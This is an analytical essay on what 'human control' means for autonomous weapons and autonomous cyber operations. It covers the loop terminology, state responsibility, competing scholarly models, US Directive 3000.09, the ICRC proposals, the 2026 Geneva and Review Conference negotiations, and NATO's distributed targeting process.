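# Human control, system control and state responsibility in automated military operations

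## Three kinds of control: over a weapon, across a force, and by a state

Armed forces increasingly rely on machines and software that act without step-by-step human direction. Governments, soldiers and scholars agree that humans should control such weapons, but they disagree about what that control consists of. Some think it lies in a person's judgement over each attack, and others in the whole military organisation, with its people, procedures and machines. International lawyers use "control" in a different sense, and are also concerned with whether a state still answers for an operation that software carried out largely by itself.

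An invented case shows how these concerns can arise together. Two states are at war, and one side's military cyber unit wants to cripple the other's supply system. Its engineers write software that contains a description of the type of database the enemy's quartermasters use, and an officer releases it into the enemy's network. The software then moves from machine to machine without human direction and wipes any database that matches the description. Two days later it has wiped eleven databases. Ten belonged to the enemy army, and the other belonged to a company that delivers medicine to civilian hospitals and had bought the same database product.

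Whether a person controlled the software depends on what the officer understood and could do, including whether the officer knew how loosely the description would match and whether a stop command would have reached the software in time. Whether the armed force controlled it as an organisation also depends on the engineers and testers, the lawyers who cleared the software, the commander who set its limits and the procedures that coordinated their work. Only the law can determine whether the loss of the eleventh database is the state's act.

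One kind of control can exist without another. If an officer releases software without understanding how it works, the damage may still count as an act of the officer's state, whereas a patriotic hacker may type every command by hand without acting for any state. A force may also test its software thoroughly but leave the decision to release it to someone who has never seen the test results. Whether anyone inside the state can be held to account for the hospital supplier's loss is a separate question, because a state can owe reparation for an act even when no court could convict anyone for it.

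### What people mean by "control"

In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2016) writes that when people hear an automated car is under control, an engineer may picture a feedback loop of sensors and actuators, a lawyer may picture a grant of authority from person to machine, and the public may picture killer robots. Smith adds that to control a thing can mean to hold it in check or to commandeer it. The officer in the invented case might be able to hold the software in check with a stop command but be unable to steer it. Smith also separates the ability to control from its exercise. Two road traffic treaties oblige drivers to be able to control their vehicles. States amended one of them so that, broadly, a driver who can override the car's systems or switch them off meets the duty, even without ever doing so.

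Commanders often use "control" to mean an arrangement among many people. In *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), an article on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Masoud Zamani points out that the US Defense Department's dictionary defines airspace control as capabilities and procedures that promote the safe, efficient and flexible use of airspace. This definition describes managing the airspace rather than flying an aircraft.

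In law, state control is a relation between a government and people outside its own structure, such as a militia or a hacking group. A lawyer who applies a test such as "effective control" asks how closely the state directed those people, and may never need to ask how their weapons worked. Zamani draws on this area of law to warn that a broad standard of human control, though useful for designing rules and reviews, may be a poor guide to decisions in battle. The tests that tie private conduct to a state would likewise be a poor guide to whether one individual aided a crime.

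"System control" means control by a military organisation as a whole, through its people, procedures and equipment, not control by the machine. Smith recommends a similar view, which treats humans as elements of a system and not merely its users, and considers those who designed the arrangement as well as the person who starts an attack. The boundary between system control and individual control is not sharp. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats testing in realistic conditions as essential to making human control meaningful. On that view, an officer's control depends partly on what testers did or failed to do long before the officer arrived.

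Diplomats have the same difficulty with the word "control". The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a report that includes a requirement of control and human judgement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the doubt is fair where control is concerned. The United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control of these weapons, while Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the report's references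 to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. All three states could accept the same wording because it left open what control involves.

### Autonomy, loops and recommendations

Autonomy is easier to define. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) describes it as a system's ability to perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar who wrote the book's chapter on the concept, gives examples of increasing autonomy, from James Watt's governor of about 1788, which kept a steam engine at a steady speed, through firewalls to the "cyber reasoning systems" of a US military research competition. Those programs looked for weaknesses in their opponents' software, wrote attacks to exploit them and repaired their own defences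 without human help during the contest.

Autonomy also belongs to particular functions, not to the whole machine. A cyber weapon might search for targets by itself but need a person's confirmation before it damages one. Its autonomy can also change during an operation if it refers a decision to an operator when something unexpected happens. Calling a weapon "autonomous" without naming the function therefore leaves out most of what matters. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon names two functions, selecting and attacking targets, which the weapon performs without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The term "autonomous cyber capability" is broader and covers software that pursues a goal in a network without continuing instructions, whether or not it attacks anything.

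McFarland's main claim is that autonomy is a form of control that people apply in advance instead of in real time. The software in the invented case executes an instruction of the form "if the database matches, wipe it", so the engineers chose its targets before the release, even though the software seems to choose them. Software that adapts or learns is harder to fit into this account, because it generates working rules that nobody wrote. McFarland replies that it does so under higher-level rules that people did write, so the process still expresses their intent.

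This is a convincing answer to talk of machines that act "independently". It does less to show that a person was in control in a sense that would reassure the hospital supplier. People can write an instruction without understanding what it will do, and the engineers' instruction covered the eleventh database although none of them had it in mind.

Unpredictability does not clearly separate autonomous systems from ordinary ones either. McFarland observes that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact steps it will take. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist writing in the same book, points out that most non-trivial automated systems are unpredictable in this way, because nearly all of them contain bugs and nobody can predict all the data they will receive.

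Military writers usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further human intervention once activated, which is how the US Defense Department defines a lethal autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* stresses that the department's categories depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication, so a crude device can be classed as more autonomous than a very advanced one.

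The invented software runs with humans out of the loop. If it asked the officer to approve each deletion, the officer would be in the loop. If it listed the coming deletions and gave the officer a minute to cancel them, the officer would be on the loop, though a minute may be too short to find out who owns a database. Longer pauses would slow the software, and Liivoja and Väljataga note that forces want autonomy for its speed, precision and capacity to handle data. They add that a human who second-guesses every step would probably defeat the purpose. Smith considers casual loop phrases "particularly unhelpful", and they do obscure some human decisions. The engineers made a decision about the attack when they described the target, yet the standard vocabulary puts them outside the loop.

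A weapon that attacks also differs from a tool that recommends. A decision-support tool might rank suspected rocket launchers for an officer, who then decides which of them, if any, to strike. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), draws the line at the capacity to select a target without human intervention. Sari's example of a weapon with this capacity is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that a crew can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. The munition selects the individual radar from a category of target that humans chose.

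The expert group's drafts draw the line in nearly the same place. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A system still fits that description if a person sets the characteristics of possible targets beforehand. By this reasoning, the database-wiping software belongs in the same category as the Harpy if software counts as a weapon, which lawyers dispute. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is still formally using a tool, so the line is a poor guide to the quality of control on either side of it.

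### The rules on attack and the responsibility of states

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most here. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

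Liivoja and Väljataga think that the duties under such rules fall on humans and states. In their view, the right question is whether humans and states can comply while using a machine, rather than the common one of whether the machine itself can comply.

The law of state responsibility determines the consequences when a state breaches an international obligation. Its main text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. The Commission says in its commentary that both attribution and breach are always necessary. No general rule requires damage to another state, but some obligations may.

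The eleven databases show why attribution and breach need separate treatment. Attribution is fairly simple for all eleven, because the cyber unit is part of the armed forces and therefore a state organ. But wiping the ten army databases in wartime may well have breached no obligation. The eleventh was a civilian object, and the argument there would be over breach, including whether the planners could feasibly have learned that civilian firms used the same product and whether they tried. Human control of the weapon is not an element under Article 2, but poor control may help to prove a breach if it meant that nobody took the precautions the law demands.

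In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) distinguish three uses of "attribution". Technical attribution is forensic work on where an operation came from and how it ran. Political attribution is a public accusation, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution treats conduct as the act of a state, and it alone is an element of a wrongful act. A foreign minister's accusation, however well founded, cannot by itself justify countermeasures. Chen and colleagues also suggest that automation may obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally presupposed. Liivoja and Väljataga are less worried, since people still decide to use a given capability in given circumstances.

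### Why the weapons and cyber debates developed apart

A case like the invented one should interest specialists in both autonomous weapons and cyber operations, but for years it fitted neither group's discussions. Liivoja and Väljataga describe the two discussions as running on "parallel tracks". They find this odd because cyber tools tend by nature to be autonomous, since they are programmed in advance to do a job beyond their programmers' reach. Stuxnet, the worm that investigators found in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2010, worked without real-time instructions from its makers.

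Part of the explanation is institutional. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons under the conventional weapons treaty concentrated on physical effects and on how to preserve human judgement. They discussed cyber security mainly as a safeguard against an enemy hacking a weapon, and avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. The officials who drafted the US directive on autonomy in weapons deliberately left out cyber capabilities because time was short and the subject was already complicated enough.

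A separate United Nations working group dealt with cyber operations. Its participants noted that autonomous features could make technology less predictable but did not think this changed the basic legal questions. Tallinn Manual 2.0, the 2017 expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, mentions autonomous operation in its definitions of "software agents" and "worms" but does not explore the legal consequences. The hardest problem for cyber lawyers was usually establishing who had carried out an operation, which arises whether or not the software is autonomous.

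So one group of specialists studied human control but wrote little about software that attacks other software, while the other refined the rules on attribution but seldom asked what the operator had understood. Diplomacy has not closed this gap. In November 2026 the states in the conventional weapons treaty failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and other military powers were able to block negotiations because the conventional weapons treaty works by consensus. The expert group instead has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The subject is lethal autonomous weapons systems, a term that does not easily fit software that wipes a database.

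## Human control over each attack

One view is that humans should control each individual attack. In 2013, Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, began to argue in its papers for a legal requirement of "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Several states that had shown little interest in banning autonomous weapons were willing to discuss controlling them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute this partly to the phrase's vagueness, which let states with opposed positions use the same words. The phrase also let diplomats avoid arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins.

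The phrase was so vague that nobody could tell whether a particular weapon met the requirement. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, tried to make it more specific in a briefing paper for diplomats who met in Geneva in April 2016.

### Premises and conditions

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, without understanding what is going on, does not substantively control the attack. The second premise rules out more, including arrangements that keep a human in the loop only in name.

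They then list what human control needs:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. It should fail gradually and not catastrophically, and an operator should be able to find out what goals it is pursuing.
- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting in which it will work.
- Timely human action, which means starting the weapon while the information is still current, and some capacity to intervene in time.
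- Accountability to a certain standard, so that identifiable people expect to face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

The officer in the hypothetical case of the eleven databases would do badly on this list. The officer knew what outcome the unit wanted but did not know how loosely the target description would match, or that civilian firms had bought the same product. By the second day, any knowledge the officer had of the network was also going out of date.

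Roff and Moyes admit that it is hard to say how much of each element is enough, and they expect the answer to be political. For them, "timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and it may come from "another system, process, or human". An automatic cut-out could therefore meet the intervention requirement, provided that a person had started the weapon with adequate information and would be accountable for the result.

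Roff and Moyes argue that humans must control each individual attack. "Attack" is a term of international humanitarian law, and they place it at the tactical level, below the plans of operational and strategic commanders. Their legal argument rests on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. They infer that the drafters expected humans to exercise judgement over each attack. On this reading, approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to. Good design beforehand and accountability afterwards support this control but cannot replace it. Roff later interpreted human control more broadly, to include the whole military organisation.

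The inference is reasonable but not compelling. Article 57 addresses human beings, but a planner could take precautions for a series of strikes at once, and the article does not fix the size of an attack. Roff and Moyes concede that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that nobody has settled how close together those objects must be or how long an attack can last. They warn that if autonomous weapons encourage armed forces to count more and more strikes as one attack, commanders will know less about each strike, and the legal duty will weaken even though its wording stays the same.

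### A requirement that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that humans must keep control of targeting but reject a single formula for all weapons. They place the Dutch government's position, that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage, at one extreme. They consider it too permissive for weapons that search for targets nobody knew about in advance. They place proposals to allow no autonomy at the other extreme. Such proposals would forbid systems that shoot down incoming shells, even though hardly anyone has objected to those systems.

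They ask instead what roles a human should play, and find three. First, the human acts as a fail-safe, because machines make kinds of mistakes that people do not. In adversarial tests, image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Second, the human remains someone a court could hold criminally responsible if the attack is unlawful. Third, the human makes the moral decision, so that no machine makes decisions about a person's life, body or property.

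That last role depends on an argument about dignity, which not everybody accepts. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares a lethal robot to a lion hunting its prey, which nobody considers disrespectful. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that Burri reduces the choice to kill or spare someone to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A reader who agrees with Burri has one less reason to support strict rules on attacking people, but must still address the problem raised by the school bus example.

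They propose "if-then" rules to apply these roles to actual weapons. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of human control, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of labour | Status in the model of Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the targets and starts any attack | Default |
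| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a human must approve each before the attack | Only by international agreement, for example against targets that humans picked at the planning stage |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can abort | Only by international agreement, for purely defensive systems aimed at objects |
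| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals set beforehand, with no further human part | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

MANTIS, a German system that shoots down incoming shells and missiles, is an easy case. It is defensive, and its targets have nobody inside. It operates in a fairly structured setting around the place it protects and does not roam in search of targets. Under the model, states could agree to level 4, where an operator watches the system and can override it. The operator may have very little time to do so, but a mistaken shot usually does little harm.

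The Harpy, by contrast, is an offensive weapon, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a hostile radar. It finds its targets only after launch, and in the meantime civilians may enter the area, or the enemy may drive a mobile radar up to a school or a hospital. The newer version can stay in the air for up to nine hours and has a limited ability to tell what else is near the signal. Each of these facts counts in favour of more human control, and none of the exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest would cover the Harpy, so a person would have to choose the radar. The Harpy is designed to attack without anyone making that choice. An operator could make it only through a communications link to the munition, which the enemy might jam.

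The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator. It cannot loiter, so the operator needs to be fairly sure that a valid target is there. Amoroso and Tamburrini still refuse it an exception, because the missile selects the individual target. They point out that an early version, which worked only in this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a human pick targets by laser. This is evidence that a military user had doubts about offensive autonomy, but it may show only that the mode did not suit one campaign among civilians, since rules of engagement are often stricter than the law.

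The model's most contestable feature is its strict default, under which levels 1 and 2 apply unless states have agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that the chance to negotiate exceptions would reassure military powers that feared for their missile defences. But a state that signed up would need other states' consent before fielding a new system at a lower level of control, and the powers with the most to lose from such an arrangement have shown little interest in it.

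### "Judgment" in place of "control"

The United States uses another standard. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems since 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department issued the current public version in January 2023. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) calls the directive the core Pentagon policy for ensuring that these weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow users to end an engagement.

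That version may not last, because President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026 and gave the department 90 days. Gallego worried that a hurried revision would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The government had published no new text by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the Directive's definitions over replacing them.

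The 2023 version keeps the original's exclusion of cyber capabilities, so the American standard of judgement does not apply to the database-wiping software.

Replacing "control" with "judgment" changes what a human has to contribute. Judgment is an assessment a person makes, whereas control is power over what happens. A gunner may judge correctly that a shell will hit only soldiers, but can do nothing about it after firing. Someone else may be able to stop every strike without thinking about any of them, like the person with the button in Roff and Moyes's premise. Their objection to that person is in effect that judgment is missing, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Roff and Moyes want both judgment and some control over the weapon, while the American wording requires only judgment.

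There is a good case for stopping there. The rules on proportionality and precautions require an assessment, and armies have always used weapons that nobody can call back. Burri argues that the worry about autonomous weapons largely goes away if a conscientious commander uses them only where they can reliably pick out people or things that it is permissible to attack. Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, defines a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without the order. A well-judged launch could meet that definition even with no link to the weapon afterwards.

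Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander also has to know that the battlefield resembles the one they expect. The commander can be less confident of this when many people and machines are interacting, and as time passes. Article 57 supports this view, since it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which they can't do without some means of noticing and acting. The choice between "judgment" and "control" therefore matters little for a missile that lands within a minute, but a great deal for a munition that searches for nine hours, because a judgment that was sound at launch may no longer hold by the time of the strike.

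The word "appropriate" also gives the department considerable discretion. Amoroso and Tamburrini admired the detail of the 2012 version, which let weapons select targets by themselves to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Supervised autonomous weapons could also defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they did not select humans as targets. But senior officials could approve exceptions, and a later administration could rewrite the policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered this a general weakness of leaving standards to national reviews, and the order of June 2026 supports them on this point, whatever the new text contains.

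### The ICRC's proposals and the Geneva report

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that combine prohibitions with restrictions. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable by design. In its latest proposals, the ICRC (2026) would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits, including supervision by a human who can intervene. One proposed limit would allow them to target only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as a tank or an air-defence radar. A bridge or a warehouse becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, which a sensor is much less likely to identify correctly.

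The ICRC's scheme, like Amoroso and Tamburrini's, is stricter about attacks on people than attacks on objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini, however, would require the higher levels of control for any weapon that states had not expressly exempted. The ICRC has no such default, which probably makes its scheme easier for governments to accept but risks allowing some new weapon that no prohibition covers.

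In Geneva, the states' expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had been working towards a formula that used both disputed words. Its draft of December 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in which "context-appropriate" has much the same function as the American "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, follows the talks. Its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's Dutch chair asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether humans could sometimes exercise control more indirectly beforehand. Article 36's original demand leaves little room for indirect control.

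A draft of July 2026 partly answered this question. It required human judgement and control, and set out four practical measures under that requirement. The ICRC supported these and a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also considered a separate provision on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability important, because it thought the provision and the ban together gave effect to the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

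The group cut some of this in the final session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft of 3 September, and the group adopted its report the next day. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the talks ran late into the night and that Washington sought flexibility over the exercise of human judgement. The Washington Post later reconstructed the last day from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. According to 谭's summary of that account, American and Russian diplomats had the group delete requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, and that users take ethical considerations into account. The meeting was closed to civil society observers, and the UN's cameras were off. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

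IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also draws on the Post, reports that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. This was the most important deletion for control over each attack, as the requirement would have come close to level 3 in Amoroso and Tamburrini's model. The adopted report still requires control and human judgement, but a state can now argue that it met those requirements before launch. Turkey reads the text in much the same way in its statement in the United Nations transcript.

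### The Review Conference and the talks in Shenzhen

The treaty's 128 parties discussed the matter again at their Seventh Review Conference in November. They gave the expert group a two-year mandate but did not decide what legal form an instrument should take. According to Jurist, the mandate comes from the conference's draft final document, which states approved on Saturday 21 November and which says the group is to "elaborate" an instrument.

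Løvold (2026) writes as a supporter of a treaty but gives a detailed chronology of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, the text on the screen used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain. At about two in the morning, the proposal had been reduced to negotiating an instrument, by consensus, that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both expressions were gone. Delegates said in the corridors that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

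States also disagreed on substance. According to Jurist, Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, arguing that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

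The United States and China reached a vaguer agreement the same month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase not limited to military decisions.

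Even in Bessent's version, "involved" is a weak word. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved in the decision, and so is an engineer who wrote the target description a year earlier. The statement suggests that neither government wants to be seen defending war without humans, but it provides no way to tell whether either has kept its word.

### Whether control over each attack defeats the purpose of autonomy

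Critics of requiring human control over each attack say that it removes the reason for having autonomous weapons, because the force can then act only as fast as a person can think about each attack. The objection is partly right, and its strength depends on which benefit the force wants from these weapons.

Requiring human control over each attack would preserve much of the speed of defensive systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a system like MANTIS fire without prior approval, and on Roff and Moyes's account a burst of interceptions could count as one attack. The requirement would also preserve precision. After a human has identified a column of tanks, several missiles can divide the tanks among themselves, and Amoroso and Tamburrini still class this as the highest level of human control because the human chose those tanks. A force would lose the ability to send a weapon out for hours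 to look for targets in places its users cannot see, or to keep attacking after the enemy has cut communications. These abilities are much of the reason some armed forces want autonomous weapons.

Amoroso and Tamburrini welcome that loss. Human control over targeting slows offensive operations to the speed of human reactions, and they think this lowers the risk that opposing machines will set each other off and start an unintended conflict. A state may find this persuasive if it expects its enemy to accept the same limit, but it will not if it expects to be the only one slowing down. This helps explain why supporters want a treaty and not just good national policies.

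A force could also keep the requirement in name only. It could declare a nine-hour search over a large area to be one attack, with one human decision at the start. Or it could give a supervisor a veto over a weapon that works too fast for anyone to follow. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, would weaken that veto further. Roff and Moyes want the requirement itself to prevent forces from stretching the meaning of "attack", but they don't say how large an attack may be. Without limits on area, duration and number of targets, control over each attack could mean almost anything. The ICRC's restrictions are more promising here because a lawyer can check whether a target was a military objective by nature without first deciding where one attack ended and the next began.

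### How far the drafting reaches cyber operations

Most of these texts do not cover software that attacks other software. Roff and Moyes's paper is an exception, because a note in it defines "machine" to include software systems. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes cyber capabilities. The Geneva group's definition covers a program only if it is a weapon or part of one. Bessent's phrase, "military decisions made with AI", read literally, would include a decision to release a worm, but there is no text that anyone could be held to.

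The ideas are easier to apply to software than the rules are, because software makes it even harder to decide what counts as an "attack". The officer's release of the database-wiping program may have been one attack or eleven, and lawyers dispute whether deleting data is an attack at all. If it was one attack, a single informed decision at the start would satisfy Roff and Moyes, but the officer's decision was not informed. If it was eleven, the officer should have ordered each deletion, which would hardly have been possible with software that spreads beyond its operator's reach.

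Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, the program would be at level 5 and forbidden. But they accept that a weapon's limits in space and time may be so tight that its choices are really those of its operators. Software could be limited in this way by restricting it to a list of particular machines that the unit had already identified as the army's, which would have excluded the eleventh database, and by making it delete itself after an hour.

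The ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature, if it applied, would push the engineers in the same direction, because the software could recognise only a commercial database product. The product is not a military objective by nature, though an army's supply records may well be. The American exception for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects would have the opposite effect if the Directive covered cyber operations. Wiping a database looks harmless by that test, which leaves out the effect on the hospitals that were waiting for the medicine.

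## Control exercised by the whole military system

Engineers, testers and a commander had made most of the important decisions before the officer released the database-wiping software. Some scholars think modern armed forces nearly always work this way. In their view, the military organisation as a whole exercises control, and a debate about the person who launches an attack rests on a mistaken idea of how attacks happen.

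In an early version of the argument, Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) concluded that in many situations a state could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks by themselves, if it followed steps like NATO's and humans kept deciding when and how to use each weapon. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof described those steps in much more detail in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018). Ekelhof studied NATO's doctrine, attended targeting courses and wargames, and spoke to more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers.

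### Who decides what in the targeting cycle

A NATO campaign begins when the North Atlantic Council, a political body made up of representatives of the member states, decides that the alliance must intervene. The Council sets objectives and approves broad "target sets" such as air defences or military storage sites. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, then takes the work through six overlapping phases, and staff often return to an earlier one.

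1. **Objectives.** The commander turns the political guidance into military tasks and passes on restrictions, for example on civilian damage.
2. **Target development.** Intelligence staff study the enemy's systems, pick out possible targets and check the information on each. Advisers examine whether a strike would be lawful and would serve the objectives. A board discusses the candidates, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one.
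3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists match a weapon to each target and estimate the civilian damage.
4. **Decision and assignment.** The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, sea or special forces.
5. **Planning and execution.** Tactical planners go through similar steps in finer detail, and a crew carries out the attack.
6. **Assessment.** Staff examine what the attack achieved and whether it was lawful, and the commander can adjust the objectives.

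Target development is among the longest of these phases, and studying a whole enemy system can take many months. Planners who want to disable an oil refinery have to know which part to strike, because hitting the wrong part could start a large fire, endanger people nearby and damage the plant beyond repair. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting, whereas the debate about autonomous weapons mostly concerns the fifth phase. In NATO's cycle people select targets several times, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use, although the usual definition of an autonomous weapon treats "selecting" a target as something the weapon does.

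*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) later set out the idea for diplomats, describing how critical decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels influence one another.

### A pilot with a planned target

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post by Ekelhof on the ICRC's blog, describes an F-16 pilot whose task is to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The bombs steer themselves by satellite. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian damage, the recommended weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast, all prepared by other people.

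The pilot then goes through the six steps of an attack, which air forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding the target means flying to the zone from which the bombs can reach it. Fixing it normally means identifying it with sensors, but the pilot cannot see through the cloud and relies on the aircraft's systems and the checks that staff made earlier. Tracking is trivial because a compound does not move. The law and the risk to civilians should be considered in the targeting step, but staff have already done this, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the bomb's angle and speed. To engage, the pilot presses the release switch at about the moment a computer suggests. The pilot can rarely assess the damage in such weather, so others may have to complete the assessment.

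The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law. The pilot flies the aircraft and presses the switch, in some low-risk cases without asking for further permission. This is uncomfortably close to the role of the person with the "fire" button, who Roff and Moyes say lacks substantive control. Ekelhof accepts that one could argue either way about whether this pilot has substantive control, but thinks the question is misplaced. Ekelhof thinks it is better to ask how the organisation controls its critical targeting decisions, and calls the answer "distributed control".

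The case shows that ordinary bombing often fails the standard that many people want to apply to autonomous weapons. It is less helpful for judging autonomous weapons themselves, because the satellite-guided bomb goes to coordinates that people chose, while a weapon that searches for targets goes to whatever matches a description. A closer comparison would be an attack on a target that appears during the mission, and Ekelhof says that the pilot's role in ensuring that such an attack is lawful may be very different. The study also leaves out self-defence systems, because crews use those without an elaborate targeting process.

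### Tracking and tracing

Ekelhof identifies where decisions are made but gives no test of whether they together amount to control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed such a test in 2018, with two necessary conditions. Wood (2026) quotes both conditions at length but disagrees with part of the test.

*Tracking* requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This requirement applies however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the final effect. These reasons include plain facts, such as the fact that an object is a tank.

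*Tracing* requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately hold those effects against them because of their role.

Neither condition requires an operator. Suppose a ship far out at sea has an automatic gun for shooting down missiles. Its designers have made it fire only at fast objects on a collision course, which covers the reasons that matter in that setting. The captain knows from trials how the gun behaves and is accountable for switching it on. The gun can meet both conditions with nobody at the console.

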